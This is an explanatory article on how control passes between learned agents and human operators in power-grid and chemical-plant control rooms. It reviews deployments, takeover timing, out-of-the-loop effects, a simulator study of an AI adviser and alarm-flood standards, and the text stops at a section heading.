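# Handing control between learned agents and control room operators under stress

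## Control rooms, learned agents and what a handover is

In a control room, a few operators remotely supervise a power grid, a refinery or a chemical plant. Automatic equipment handles most of the moment-to-moment control, and the operators watch it, correct it and take over when it fails. In some control rooms that equipment now includes learned agents, which are controllers or advisers whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules written by an engineer. A handover is the transfer of control between a learned agent and an operator, in either direction, along with the information the receiver needs to use it. Most handovers happen during normal operation and cause no trouble, but they become difficult when the plant or grid is already disturbed and there are only minutes left to act.

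### Two kinds of control room

A high-voltage grid belongs to a transmission system operator, a company such as TenneT in the Netherlands or RTE in France. TenneT's control room teams run security studies, congestion analysis and capacity calculations around the clock, according to DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). Congestion means that a line or transformer is over its limit, or would be if one other element failed. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how RTE's staff deal with it. An operator sits in front of dozens of screens, suspects a problem, thinks of a remedy from experience, tries it in a simulator and carries it out. The remedy may be a change of topology (the way the grid's lines and substations connect), a change in a power station's output, a small cut in consumption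 or the use of a battery. At TenneT, operators give directions for a switching action by telephone, so they may never touch the equipment themselves (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, 2026).

Some things on a grid happen without anyone's approval. Automatic controls adjust the output of generators every few seconds to keep supply and demand balanced. Relays disconnect a line that has carried too much current for too long, and some grids have schemes that switch equipment automatically after a particular fault. People also make routine adjustments all day, but emergencies are much rarer, and any one operator sees few of them in a year. CAISO, the California grid operator, also oversees reliability for much of the western United States through a service called RC West. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026) reports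 61 energy emergency alerts across that whole area in 2024, 23 in 2025 and 10 in 2026 up to late August. Of the 61 alerts in 2024, 38 were watches, the lowest level. In the summer of 2026, RC West twice resorted to cutting off customers to relieve the transmission network, both times because of wildfires.

A process control room, by contrast, centres on the distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers that reads the plant's sensors and moves its valves. The DCS runs hundreds of simple feedback loops, called PID loops, each of which holds one temperature, pressure or level near a target. Many plants add advanced process control, which coordinates several loops at once. Separate interlocks shut equipment down if a measurement crosses a hard limit. The DCS also sends the operator alarms, which signal that a measured value or device needs a response.

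People handle whatever the loops do badly. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, one distillation column needed a person to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. That is nearly a hundred interventions a day.

### Advice and control

Most learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. The program observes the state of an environment (usually a simulator), picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many runs, training shifts the program towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated grid of 118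 substations and 186 lines. The agent observed line loads, topology, generation and demand, and could change the topology every five simulated minutes. Its reward fell as the lines became more overloaded.

Combined with a conventional optimiser that adjusts generators, this agent had a survival rate of 82% in simulation, against 75% for the optimiser alone. The same researchers then tested the effect of forecast errors by altering the wind generation after the agent had made its plans. More than three quarters of its switching actions still reduced congestion, but a small share left lines much more overloaded than doing nothing would have. Handovers matter because of these cases. An agent that performs better than the alternative on average can still need somebody to step in on particular days, and operators can't tell from the average which days those will be.

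Engineers can connect an agent to the plant in two ways. In decision support, the agent proposes actions and a person carries them out or approves them. In closed-loop control, the agent's actions go to the plant without a person approving each one. The same trained agent can work in either arrangement, but the consequences of failure differ. If the agent fails in decision support, the operator loses its suggestions but still controls the plant, whereas in closed-loop control something else has to take over immediately.

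### What is in use

Decision support is the norm on the grids. TenneT's GridOptions tool is the best documented case, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a system that covers nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Each evening, it gives operators a set of switching strategies for the next day, with the forecast line loadings for each, and the operator chooses. A strategy with few switching actions often lowers the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. GridOptions optimises by exhaustive calculation, without learning, so it is not strictly a learned agent, but operators work with it as they would with one.

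The first deployment of GridOptions used a fixed shortlist of strategies, revised about once a month, although its designers could have generated new ones every day. They chose the shortlist partly because the computation was slow and partly because operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can apply it, even with a whole evening available. Koster and colleagues listened to TenneT operators thinking aloud as they worked and found that time pressure rises as real time approaches, while uncertainty about the forecast falls. They have since designed interaction patterns for real-time use, but GridOptions still only advises, so operators can ignore it and do not need a switch to turn it off.

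Other grid companies are at a similar stage. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found that topology optimisation was partially developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, and judged the technology to be at an early stage. Elia Group, the parent of the Belgian grid operator, publishes the engine of a tool that proposes topologies to its operators. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* treats decision support as the cheaper way to introduce the technology, since it adds to existing practice without replacing any of it.

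CAISO's agents, by contrast, use large language models to process outage requests, in which the owner of a power station or line asks permission to take it out of service. Until recently staff did this by hand, reading each request, looking up past records and procedures, and running calculations. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that the agents were still being tested individually in July 2025. A year later they were in production. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which sells the system, cites CAISO's figures from a conference panel in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. By those figures, the system analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, in a process that used to take about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Human reviewers have final authority and can override a recommendation.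 One agent also monitors critical outages continuously and alerts staff when conditions change. In a handover, a warning is a signal that a learned agent needs the operator's attention because it may be unable to cope. This agent comes closer to giving one than the others do, but its alerts are about the grid, not its own limits.

Closed-loop control by learned agents exists mainly in process plants and building systems. Google's data centres were an early case. Cooling Post reported in 2018 that the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the best combination to the site, where the local control system checked it before acting. DeepMind (2018), the Google laboratory that built the agent, added that the agent discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Operators could leave AI control at any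 time, and control then passed to the rules already installed on site. Those rules served as a fallback controller, a simpler, more conservative controller that takes over when the learned agent is not operating.

The ENEOS column at Yokkaichi is the longest-running example in a chemical plant. Engineers trained the agent on a simulator built from plant data. For six months it only advised, and operators typed in the valve settings they accepted. In early 2022 it ran the column in closed loop for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. Yokogawa (2023), the control-system company that developed the algorithm with a Japanese university, announced the agent's formal adoption after almost another year of running. By 2026 it had been in control for more than four years, and ENEOS says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control. Rule-based limits constrain the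 agent, and the plant's alarms and interlocks work independently of it. These figures come from ENEOS and Yokogawa, which both have an interest in reporting success, and Yokogawa also sponsored some of the press coverage.

Operators at Yokkaichi can stop the agent and return to ordinary DCS operation, but it is less clear how free they felt to do so. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days, "asking if it was OK to stop the AI". They were nervous because the valves were moving in ways they would not have thought of. There was no manual takeover in that period, so none of the calls can have ended with the agent switched off.

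A larger trial is under way at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several coordinated agents of the same type that directly control acid gas removal there, with the existing control system's safety functions still in place. Evaluation was continuing when the companies announced the trial in October 2025.

Differences in scale and risk probably explain why learned agents give advice on grids but control equipment in plants. A distillation column is one unit with a few valves, a good simulator and interlocks around it. A transmission grid is an interconnected system that can span a country, and the effects of a wrong switching action can spread. Records also matter. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found that utilities so far use AI mostly for demand forecasts and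 maintenance, and that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

### The steps of a handover and the time they take

When a closed-loop agent warns that it may be unable to cope, five things must happen before the plant is safe again. The operator must notice the warning. They must then get oriented by working out what state the plant is in, what the agent has been doing and what is about to go wrong. Next, they must choose a remedy and then carry it out, whether by a click, a typed setting or a phone call to a substation. Finally, the plant must respond, which takes time because a valve or a generator does not change the flow immediately.

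Against this stands the lead time, which runs from the agent's warning to the moment at which it would be too late to act. In the arithmetic below, "too late" means the point by which the remedy must already have taken effect, such as the moment when a relay disconnects an overloaded line. The handover succeeds only if

lead time > notice + orient + decide + act + plant response.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), who include staff of RTE and TenneT, describe the same constraint by working back from the deadline in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. Each action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Noticing, orienting and deciding must all be finished by then.

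This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of remedy matters. An agent that controls a region's grid topology warns that a line is overloading and that it has found no safe action. The relay will disconnect the line 12 minutes after the warning. The operator can reconfigure a substation or ask a power station to change its output.

| Step (invented figures, in minutes) | Reconfigure a substation | Change a power station's output |
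|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Orient | 3 | 3 |
| Decide | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Act | 2 | 1 |
| Plant response | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 17 |
| Margin against a lead time of 12 | 3 to spare | 5 too late |

With the substation, the operator must decide within nine minutes of the warning and is ready after six. With the power station, the operator must decide within one minute, having barely begun to look at the screens. This contrast is realistic, even if the figures are not. Marot and colleagues point out that switching a line is quick, while starting up generation can take hours. A warning 12 minutes ahead is therefore early enough for some remedies and too late for others, and the operator may not know which until they have finished orienting.

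Orienting is also the step most likely to run long. If the operator in the example needs seven minutes instead of three to build a picture after watching a quiet screen all night, the substation remedy takes 13 minutes and fails too. A designer who checks the condition against average times will approve handovers that fail whenever the operator is slower than average, so the check needs to use the times of a slow handover on a bad night. The sum is a simplification, since operators go back a step when a simulation gives a poor result, and a quick partial remedy can sometimes push the deadline back.

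### Who starts the handover

In the example, the agent gave up control, which is the hardest case because the operator has to work out the situation from scratch when time is already limited. A fallback controller makes this much easier. At Google, the on-site rules could keep the cooling going while people worked out what was wrong. At Yokkaichi, the DCS resumes, but it had never managed those two valves by itself, so somebody presumably has to go back to adjusting them by hand.

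An operator who takes control unprompted has already done much of the noticing and orienting, because that is what made them want to step in. The danger is that they misjudge the agent. An agent that works well may do things that look wrong, as the callers at Yokkaichi found, and an operator who stops it replaces good control with worse. The operator may also make the opposite error and leave a failing agent in charge because it has always been right before, which uses up lead time before anyone has started to count it.

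Returning control to the agent seldom has a deadline, so the operator can wait for a calm moment. The operator now has to pass information to the agent, which otherwise has only its sensor readings. If the operator has agreed by telephone to keep a line lightly loaded while a crew works nearby, the agent will not account for that agreement unless somebody enters it as a constraint. After an hour of manual recovery, the plant may also be in a condition that the agent's training did not cover.

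In the remaining case, the agent takes control from the operator. Conventional automation does this whenever a relay disconnects a line without operator approval. A learned agent would do it because the operator is too slow, absent or about to make a mistake. The time condition then favours the agent, since a machine can notice, decide and act in seconds. Speed alone does not settle whether the agent should have the authority to take control.

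### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this was clear long before learned agents existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper that used power networks as an opening example and has shaped the study of control rooms ever since. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks people are slow and unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are by nature the hardest parts of the job. The main one is taking over when the automation meets a situation it cannot handle.

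The second half of the argument is that the same automation removes the operator's preparation for that task. People keep a skill by using it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Controlling a plant by hand also keeps an operator aware of its present state in a way that merely watching does not. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. That is longer than the entire lead time in the invented example above. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because it so rarely needs a person to step in.

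Marot and colleagues apply this to the grid. As automation grows, operators ought to become more skilled and less loaded so that they can deal with new and difficult situations, but they naturally tend to become less skilled and more loaded. It can already take an operator months to learn an unfamiliar part of the network. Marot and colleagues think decision support has the same problem, because staff may come to rely on persuasive recommendations and gradually lose the expertise they would need without them.

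One reply to Bainbridge is to build a better fallback controller, so that the operator never has to take over in a hurry. This helps with the failures its designer foresaw but leaves the operator to handle the unforeseen ones. Another reply comes from the Yokkaichi staff, who say that people gain new know-how from watching the agent move both valves at once, which a human cannot do. That may be so, but watching a skill is weaker practice than using it, and how much ability operators lose has to be measured. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators missed about 3,360 rounds of practice during the agent's first 35 days in control, though they remained responsible for the column throughout.

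## Taking over after passive monitoring, and under stress

Orienting takes even longer after a long quiet spell of watching automation that needs no help. It also takes longer under stress during the disturbance, when the operator has little time, a lot to do and something to fear. These two conditions often occur together, since automation tends to hand back control in the situations that people also find hardest, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

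### Out of the loop

Situation awareness means knowing what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose a pump is drawing liquid from a storage tank. Perception is reading that the pressure has dropped, comprehension is realising that the nitrogen meant to fill the empty space isn't arriving, and projection is working out that the tank will collapse inwards within minutes. An operator who has only watched the automation and has lost this awareness is out of the loop.

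Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave three reasons why monitoring erodes this awareness: people check a system less often when they trust it, they process information passively without having to use it, and automation changes the feedback they get, sometimes removing cues they relied on. Bainbridge pointed out that operators mostly keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, with few raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so an operator who has made no decisions all night has very little of it.

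Endsley and Kiris tested the idea with a car navigation task. An expert system (a program that reasons from written rules) helped people choose routes, at levels from no help to full automation. Then the system failed and people had to choose for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and the slower people also had lower situation awareness. People still perceived the basic data about as well as before, but they understood less of what it meant for their goal. Intermediate levels, at which the person still took part in the choice, did less damage.

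This matters for the design of warnings because an operator who is out of the loop may notice a warning promptly and read every number on the screen correctly, but still need minutes to understand how the numbers fit together. A louder warning shortens only the time it takes to notice. The task was very different from control room work, though, and no one was in danger.

### What stress does to a takeover

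Stress here covers three things that can occur separately: time pressure, workload and threat. Time pressure is having less time than the task seems to need. Workload is the mental effort the tasks demand. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2023) note in *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* that the kind and amount of workload both vary in a nuclear control room as the immediate task changes. Threat is the prospect of serious harm to people, the plant or the operator's own career.

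During a takeover, people under time pressure look at fewer sources and accept the first explanation that fits, so they orient themselves faster but less reliably. High workload mainly makes them more likely to miss a new signal, because it has to compete with everything else for their attention. It also makes them lose their place in a procedure. Threat narrows attention to whatever seems most dangerous, which helps if the operator is worried about the right thing but makes a wrong diagnosis harder to drop. Stress doesn't slow the plant's own response, but delay can make the remedy larger, since a tank that has lost more pressure needs more nitrogen.

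Passive monitoring mostly makes operators slower to take over, whereas stress can also make them rush steps that need more time. An operator who orients in one minute but misdiagnoses the fault has met the deadline and still failed, though the handover would count as a success if only time were measured.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to see how people's performance changes with the degree of automation. The degree is higher when a machine does more of the work, and when it handles later stages in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse and had lower situation awareness.

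Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They hold that automation leads to poor performance after it fails because operators lose situation awareness while it is working. The meta-analysis also suggested that the harm begins roughly where a machine moves from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. Most of the grid advisers described earlier are past that point, because they propose switching strategies. By this account, decision support can put operators out of the loop even when they approve every action.

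Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the finding carries over to real control rooms. They tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The expected trade-off didn't appear. They had already expressed doubts in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, where they listed a series of simulator experiments going back to 1997, most of them at the Halden reactor project in Norway, and called them a road to disillusionment. They have also written that designers should rely on experiments in complex settings more than on "models of questionable predictive value".

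Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study wasn't a proper test of the lumberjack effect because the degree of automation had made no difference in it. The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation improves performance in routine work but worsens it when the automation fails. If the extra automation brings no measurable benefit in routine work, there is no reason to expect the loss when it fails. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a refutation, but it doesn't answer Jamieson and Skraaning's practical point. If a realistic change in automation has no visible effect on expert crews, a model built on the degree of automation won't help much in designing their control room.

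The participants' experience is probably part of the explanation. Nuclear operators train regularly in simulators and know the plant well, so they can work out its current state faster than a student who learned the task that morning. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If she was right, the absence of a trade-off among today's experts could be temporary.

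The setting also differs. A nuclear crew has several people with different roles, and one may stay in the loop when another drops out. One of the Halden results in the 2018 talk fits this, since the effect of a handheld device on how well operators understood the process depended on their role in the crew. Experienced crews are scarce, so simulator studies tend to be small and can miss moderate effects.

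Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, reports evidence from rail signalling, another expert job. Perceived workload fell as automation rose, both in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the disruption was to the train service, and the automation kept working, so these results support only the first half of the lumberjack effect, that more automation helps as long as it doesn't fail.

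The trade-off is therefore well supported for simple tasks and for people with little training, but unsettled for expert crews. It is sensible for a plant about to install a learned agent to assume that the trade-off applies to its own operators until they show otherwise in a simulator, because some unneeded training would do less harm than a failed takeover.

### The formaldehyde plant experiment

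None of these studies involved a learned agent. A group of European researchers has since put one in a simulated process control room and published at least six papers on the results. The main report is *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). Participants supervised a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, with six sections and 80 possible alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. One of the screens showed an alarm list, a set of procedures and a production graph. For 25 of the 48 participants, that screen also had a box with suggestions from an adviser, while the other 23 had the same setup without the box.

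Each participant went through three scenarios:

- **Pressure control failure.** The automatic control of nitrogen into the methanol tank stops working. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow before the pressure drops too far.
- **Nitrogen supply failure.** The main nitrogen source itself fails. The operator must switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime so that the pressure falls more gently.
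- **Cooling failure with an alarm overload.** A temperature control fails in the heat recovery section and can't be repaired from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and must keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the session while alarms pile up.

All three are takeovers from conventional automation, with a partly learned adviser helping the person who takes over. The third included stress by design, but it did not include passive monitoring, because the fault in the tank scenarios began only 60 seconds after the start. Nobody had time to lose track of the process, so the experiment provides evidence about advice under pressure but little about takeovers at the end of a quiet night shift.

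#### How the adviser works

The adviser has two parts. The first is an influence diagram, a network that links the plant's variables, the operator's possible decisions and the costs of what may follow. The researchers built it largely from the physical equations of the process, so this part is not learned. Each link carries probabilities, for example of a certain tank pressure given the amount of nitrogen and the free volume. For every possible action *a*, the diagram calculates an expected utility:

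EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here *h* ranges over the possible outcomes, *e* is the evidence from the sensors, P is the probability of an outcome given that evidence, and U is the outcome's value, which is negative for a loss. For instance, an exploding tank costs about a million dollars. The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommends the action with the highest expected utility.

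The diagram also detects faults, by checking whether the readings make sense together:

conf(e) = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

If the score is above zero, the readings occur together less often than they would by chance, which suggests that something is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time. By chance, both would be true 4.5% of the time, but they are true together only 1% of the time. The natural logarithm of 4.5 divided by 1 is about 1.5, so the readings conflict. The adviser then uses the diagram to test possible faults. If adding "the control valve has failed" to the evidence takes the score below zero, that fault explains the readings, and the adviser can report it before any alarm sounds.

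The diagram sorts continuous quantities into ranges, so it can recommend a nitrogen flow only as a range. The adviser's second part, a set of reinforcement learning agents, gives an exact figure. Each agent specialises in one kind of abnormal situation, and its reward falls as the process variables move away from their targets. In the first scenario, the diagram recommended 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the agent recommended 5.6.

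Under a safety rule, the operator sees the agent's value only if it lies inside the diagram's interval. Otherwise, the adviser discards the value and shows only the procedure and the interval (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). It would discard a proposal of 9 cubic metres an hour, for example.

The rule limits how wrong the learned part can be, and an engineer can check that limit without understanding the neural network. But the limit is only as reliable as the diagram. In the second scenario, the diagram first indicates a control valve fault and identifies the failed nitrogen source only when it re-evaluates ten seconds later. During those ten seconds, a learned value could fall within an interval meant for the wrong fault. The approach is also hard to scale. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a diagram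 of the entire process infeasible within their project and built a smaller one just for the third scenario.

#### Speed and performance

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured reaction time, which runs until the operator switches the relevant control to manual, and response time, which runs until the operator makes the correct adjustment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adviser had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

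| Scenario and measure | Without adviser: mean seconds (standard deviation) | With adviser: mean seconds (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control, reaction | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | below 0.01 |
| Pressure control, response | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply, reaction | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply, response | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | below 0.01 |
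| Alarm overload, reaction | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.14 |
| Alarm overload, response | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | 0.08 |

With the adviser, people took the first step almost three minutes sooner in the first scenario and more than three minutes sooner in the second. These gains are very large by the standards of the time condition. However, only the reaction time differs significantly in the first scenario, and neither measure does in the alarm overload.

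Much of the gain probably comes from noticing faults earlier. The adviser could report a fault before the pressure alarm, whereas people without it presumably waited for that alarm. The study design can't separate the effect of an early warning from that of a recommended remedy, because the same box delivered both. A simple fault detector with no learned part might have produced most of the improvement.

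In the first scenario, the standard deviation of reaction times was almost three times as large with the adviser as without it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed during the sessions that several participants didn't notice the suggestion immediately, as they report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. The adviser may have saved slow operators much less time than the difference in average reaction times.

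In the last row of the table, a higher number is probably better. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the whole experiment, defines response time in the third scenario as survival time, which is how long the operator kept the reactor under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, as seems likely, the group with the adviser kept control for nearly two minutes less. The difference isn't significant, but it is in the opposite direction from the results in the other two scenarios.

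#### Awareness and workload

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people fill in a questionnaire after the scenario, rating such things as how complex the situation was and how well they understood it. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an observer asks them questions during the scenario. SART is easy to administer, but people who have missed something important don't know that they missed it. SPAM gets closer to what people know at the time, but it interrupts them, and some participants found the questions intrusive when alarms were coming in.

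SART showed no difference between the groups. SPAM scores were significantly lower with the adviser, both overall and on the monitoring and intervention components, but the difference on the third component, planning, was not significant. On the face of it, this is the lumberjack pattern in a learned system, as operators acted faster but understood less, and did not sense that anything was missing.

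However, the SPAM comparison has a serious weakness. Most participants answered the questions at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, state that the adviser group were asked theirs immediately after specific actions, and that some of them got the first question as early as the second minute. According to the notes on the sessions, people without the adviser were also asked which alarm needed checking first and why, while people with it were asked what the adviser's suggestion was about. The two groups were therefore tested on different knowledge at different times, which may partly explain a lower score.

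Eye-tracking gives some independent support. Abbas and colleagues found that during critical alarms, people with the adviser looked mostly at the suggestion and the control they had to adjust, and less at the procedures. That would explain a weaker understanding of the plant, though where people looked doesn't show what they understood. Within the adviser group, those who followed the learned values more closely had higher SPAM scores. But this group's SPAM questions were about the advice, so people who followed it would naturally answer them better, even if it didn't improve their awareness.

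The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration. The total score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59), and neither did mental demand. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser. Average heart rate was also lower, but the difference was only borderline significant.

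#### Where the papers claim too much

The abstracts of both 2024 papers make claims that their results don't fully support. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, based on the frustration scale and a borderline heart rate result. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that the adviser increased situation awareness, the finding that matters most for a takeover. Their own results and discussion report lower awareness with the adviser.

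The papers also disagree about overall performance, a grade of optimal, good or poor based mainly on how quickly the operator cleared the critical alarm. Mietkiewicz and colleagues reported better grades with the adviser in the first two scenarios and no difference in the third (p = 1.00). Abbas and colleagues averaged the three scenarios and reported higher overall performance without the adviser, but wrote in their discussion that it was higher with the adviser. They don't explain how they turned the grades into numbers, so higher values in their plot may mean worse performance. They also report 47 participants, although their two groups add up to 48.

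Because of these slips, the comparisons by scenario are a better guide than any overall verdict. The slips do not undermine the timing results, which are large and appear again in the later analysis.

### The 2025 analyses

The 48 participants were part of a larger experiment with 92 people in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and an unsorted alarm list, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth also had the adviser. The 2025 analysis by Amazu and colleagues used data from 87 of the 92 people. The fair test of the adviser is to compare the fourth group with the third, since only the adviser differed between them.

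In the first two scenarios, the adviser group again reacted sooner, recovered the pressure faster and had fewer alarms. In the second, they also set the controls more accurately, and the consequences for the plant were less severe. In the alarm overload scenario, the only significant difference was that the adviser group acknowledged more alarms. The share of people who failed outright did not differ significantly in any scenario. Nearly everyone succeeded in the first scenario because it was so easy, which left little room to improve.

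Amazu and colleagues then fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the alarm overload, the models rank the groups differently:

| Model | Unsorted alarms | Sorted alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The adviser group comes third in one model and first in the other, probably because of the form of the regression. The regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so it assumes that every step from group one to group four changes the odds in the same direction, in every scenario. Sorting the alarms clearly helped, and the regression extends that benefit to the adviser whether or not the adviser helped. The Bayesian network makes no such assumption, so it is the better guide here, but with 21 people in each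 of the last two groups, the gap between 0.36 and 0.31 amounts to about one person. Neither model is good evidence that the adviser helps or harms in an overload. Only sorting the alarms, a much simpler measure for dealing with alarm floods, significantly reduced failures there.

Speed may also be a poor way to judge handovers. The adviser had its largest effect on reaction time, but reaction time did not help to predict failure in either model. The best predictors were the scenario and the number of alarms. When the researchers added the questionnaires, people who rated their awareness lower and their workload higher were more likely to have failed. However, they gave those ratings after the scenario, when many must have known how it had gone.

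*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) measured physiological signs of stress in 41 participants. After adjusting for baseline differences where the data allowed it, the study found no significant effect of the adviser on pulse, skin temperature or the skin's electrical activity. Pupil diameter was smaller with the adviser, at about 3.3 against 3.5 to 3.6 (p = 0.003). This usually indicates less mental effort, but pupils also react to light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screen. The analysis found no sign that the effect varied with the scenario (p = 0.849), although the abstract says the benefit appeared particularly in complex scenarios. Even if the adviser made the overload less effortful, participants did not handle it significantly better.

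The session notes suggest why. In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but they all kept going back to the other alarms. An adviser that recommends a cooling temperature doesn't reduce this distraction, and its suggestions are one more thing to read. Some participants tried to follow both the adviser and the on-screen procedure, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the adviser. One participant clicked the emergency shutdown when they meant to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The layout was flawed, but a hurried operator is more likely to make this kind of mistake.

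Most participants were chemical engineering students with about an hour of training. Experienced operators might have ignored the irrelevant alarms more easily and gained less from the adviser in the first two scenarios. Researchers in this field often settle for novices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments to work out how to use novices in research on nuclear control rooms, where the real work depends on experts.

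The researchers' recommendations differ. Mietkiewicz and colleagues would reserve the adviser for when time pressure rules out the normal procedure, and otherwise encourage operators to work through the procedure. In their notes on the sessions, Amazu and colleagues advise against showing suggestions immediately, so that operators use their own judgement first. Abbas and colleagues address who should have authority, and would have the agent ask to take over when a model predicts that the operator is about to fail.

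Holding back the suggestions might protect awareness, but it would also remove the early notice that probably produced most of the three-minute gain. The adviser also showed no clear benefit in the scenario with the greatest pressure. A possible compromise is to report the detected fault at once and recommend a remedy only when the operator asks for it. None of these experiments included that design, although it could be tested on the same simulator with one more group.

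## Alarm floods

The overload scenario in the formaldehyde plant experiment simulated an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them. Floods matter for handovers because a disturbance that a learned agent cannot control usually also sets off alarms. The operator then has to work out what is happening while more alarms arrive.

### The numbers that define a flood

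Engineers usually take their criteria from two documents, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191. ISA-18.2 is an American standard for alarm systems in process plants, and IEC 62682 is its close international counterpart. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) points out that no plant can claim to comply with EEMUA 191, because it contains no mandatory requirements.

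The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, defines a flood as beginning when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a brief lull from splitting one flood into two. In steady operation, the target is about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover.

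The two documents agree on that average, but sources differ on EEMUA's limit for a disturbance. ABB gives it as fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes, the same as IEC 62682, while the IChemE Safety Centre gives it as 20. Both sources predate the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

ISA-18.2 also sets a target of less than 1% of the time in flood, which allows up to 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. An 11-minute flood takes up only 0.025% of the month, so a plant can meet the target even if alarms overwhelm its operators in every serious disturbance.

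### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

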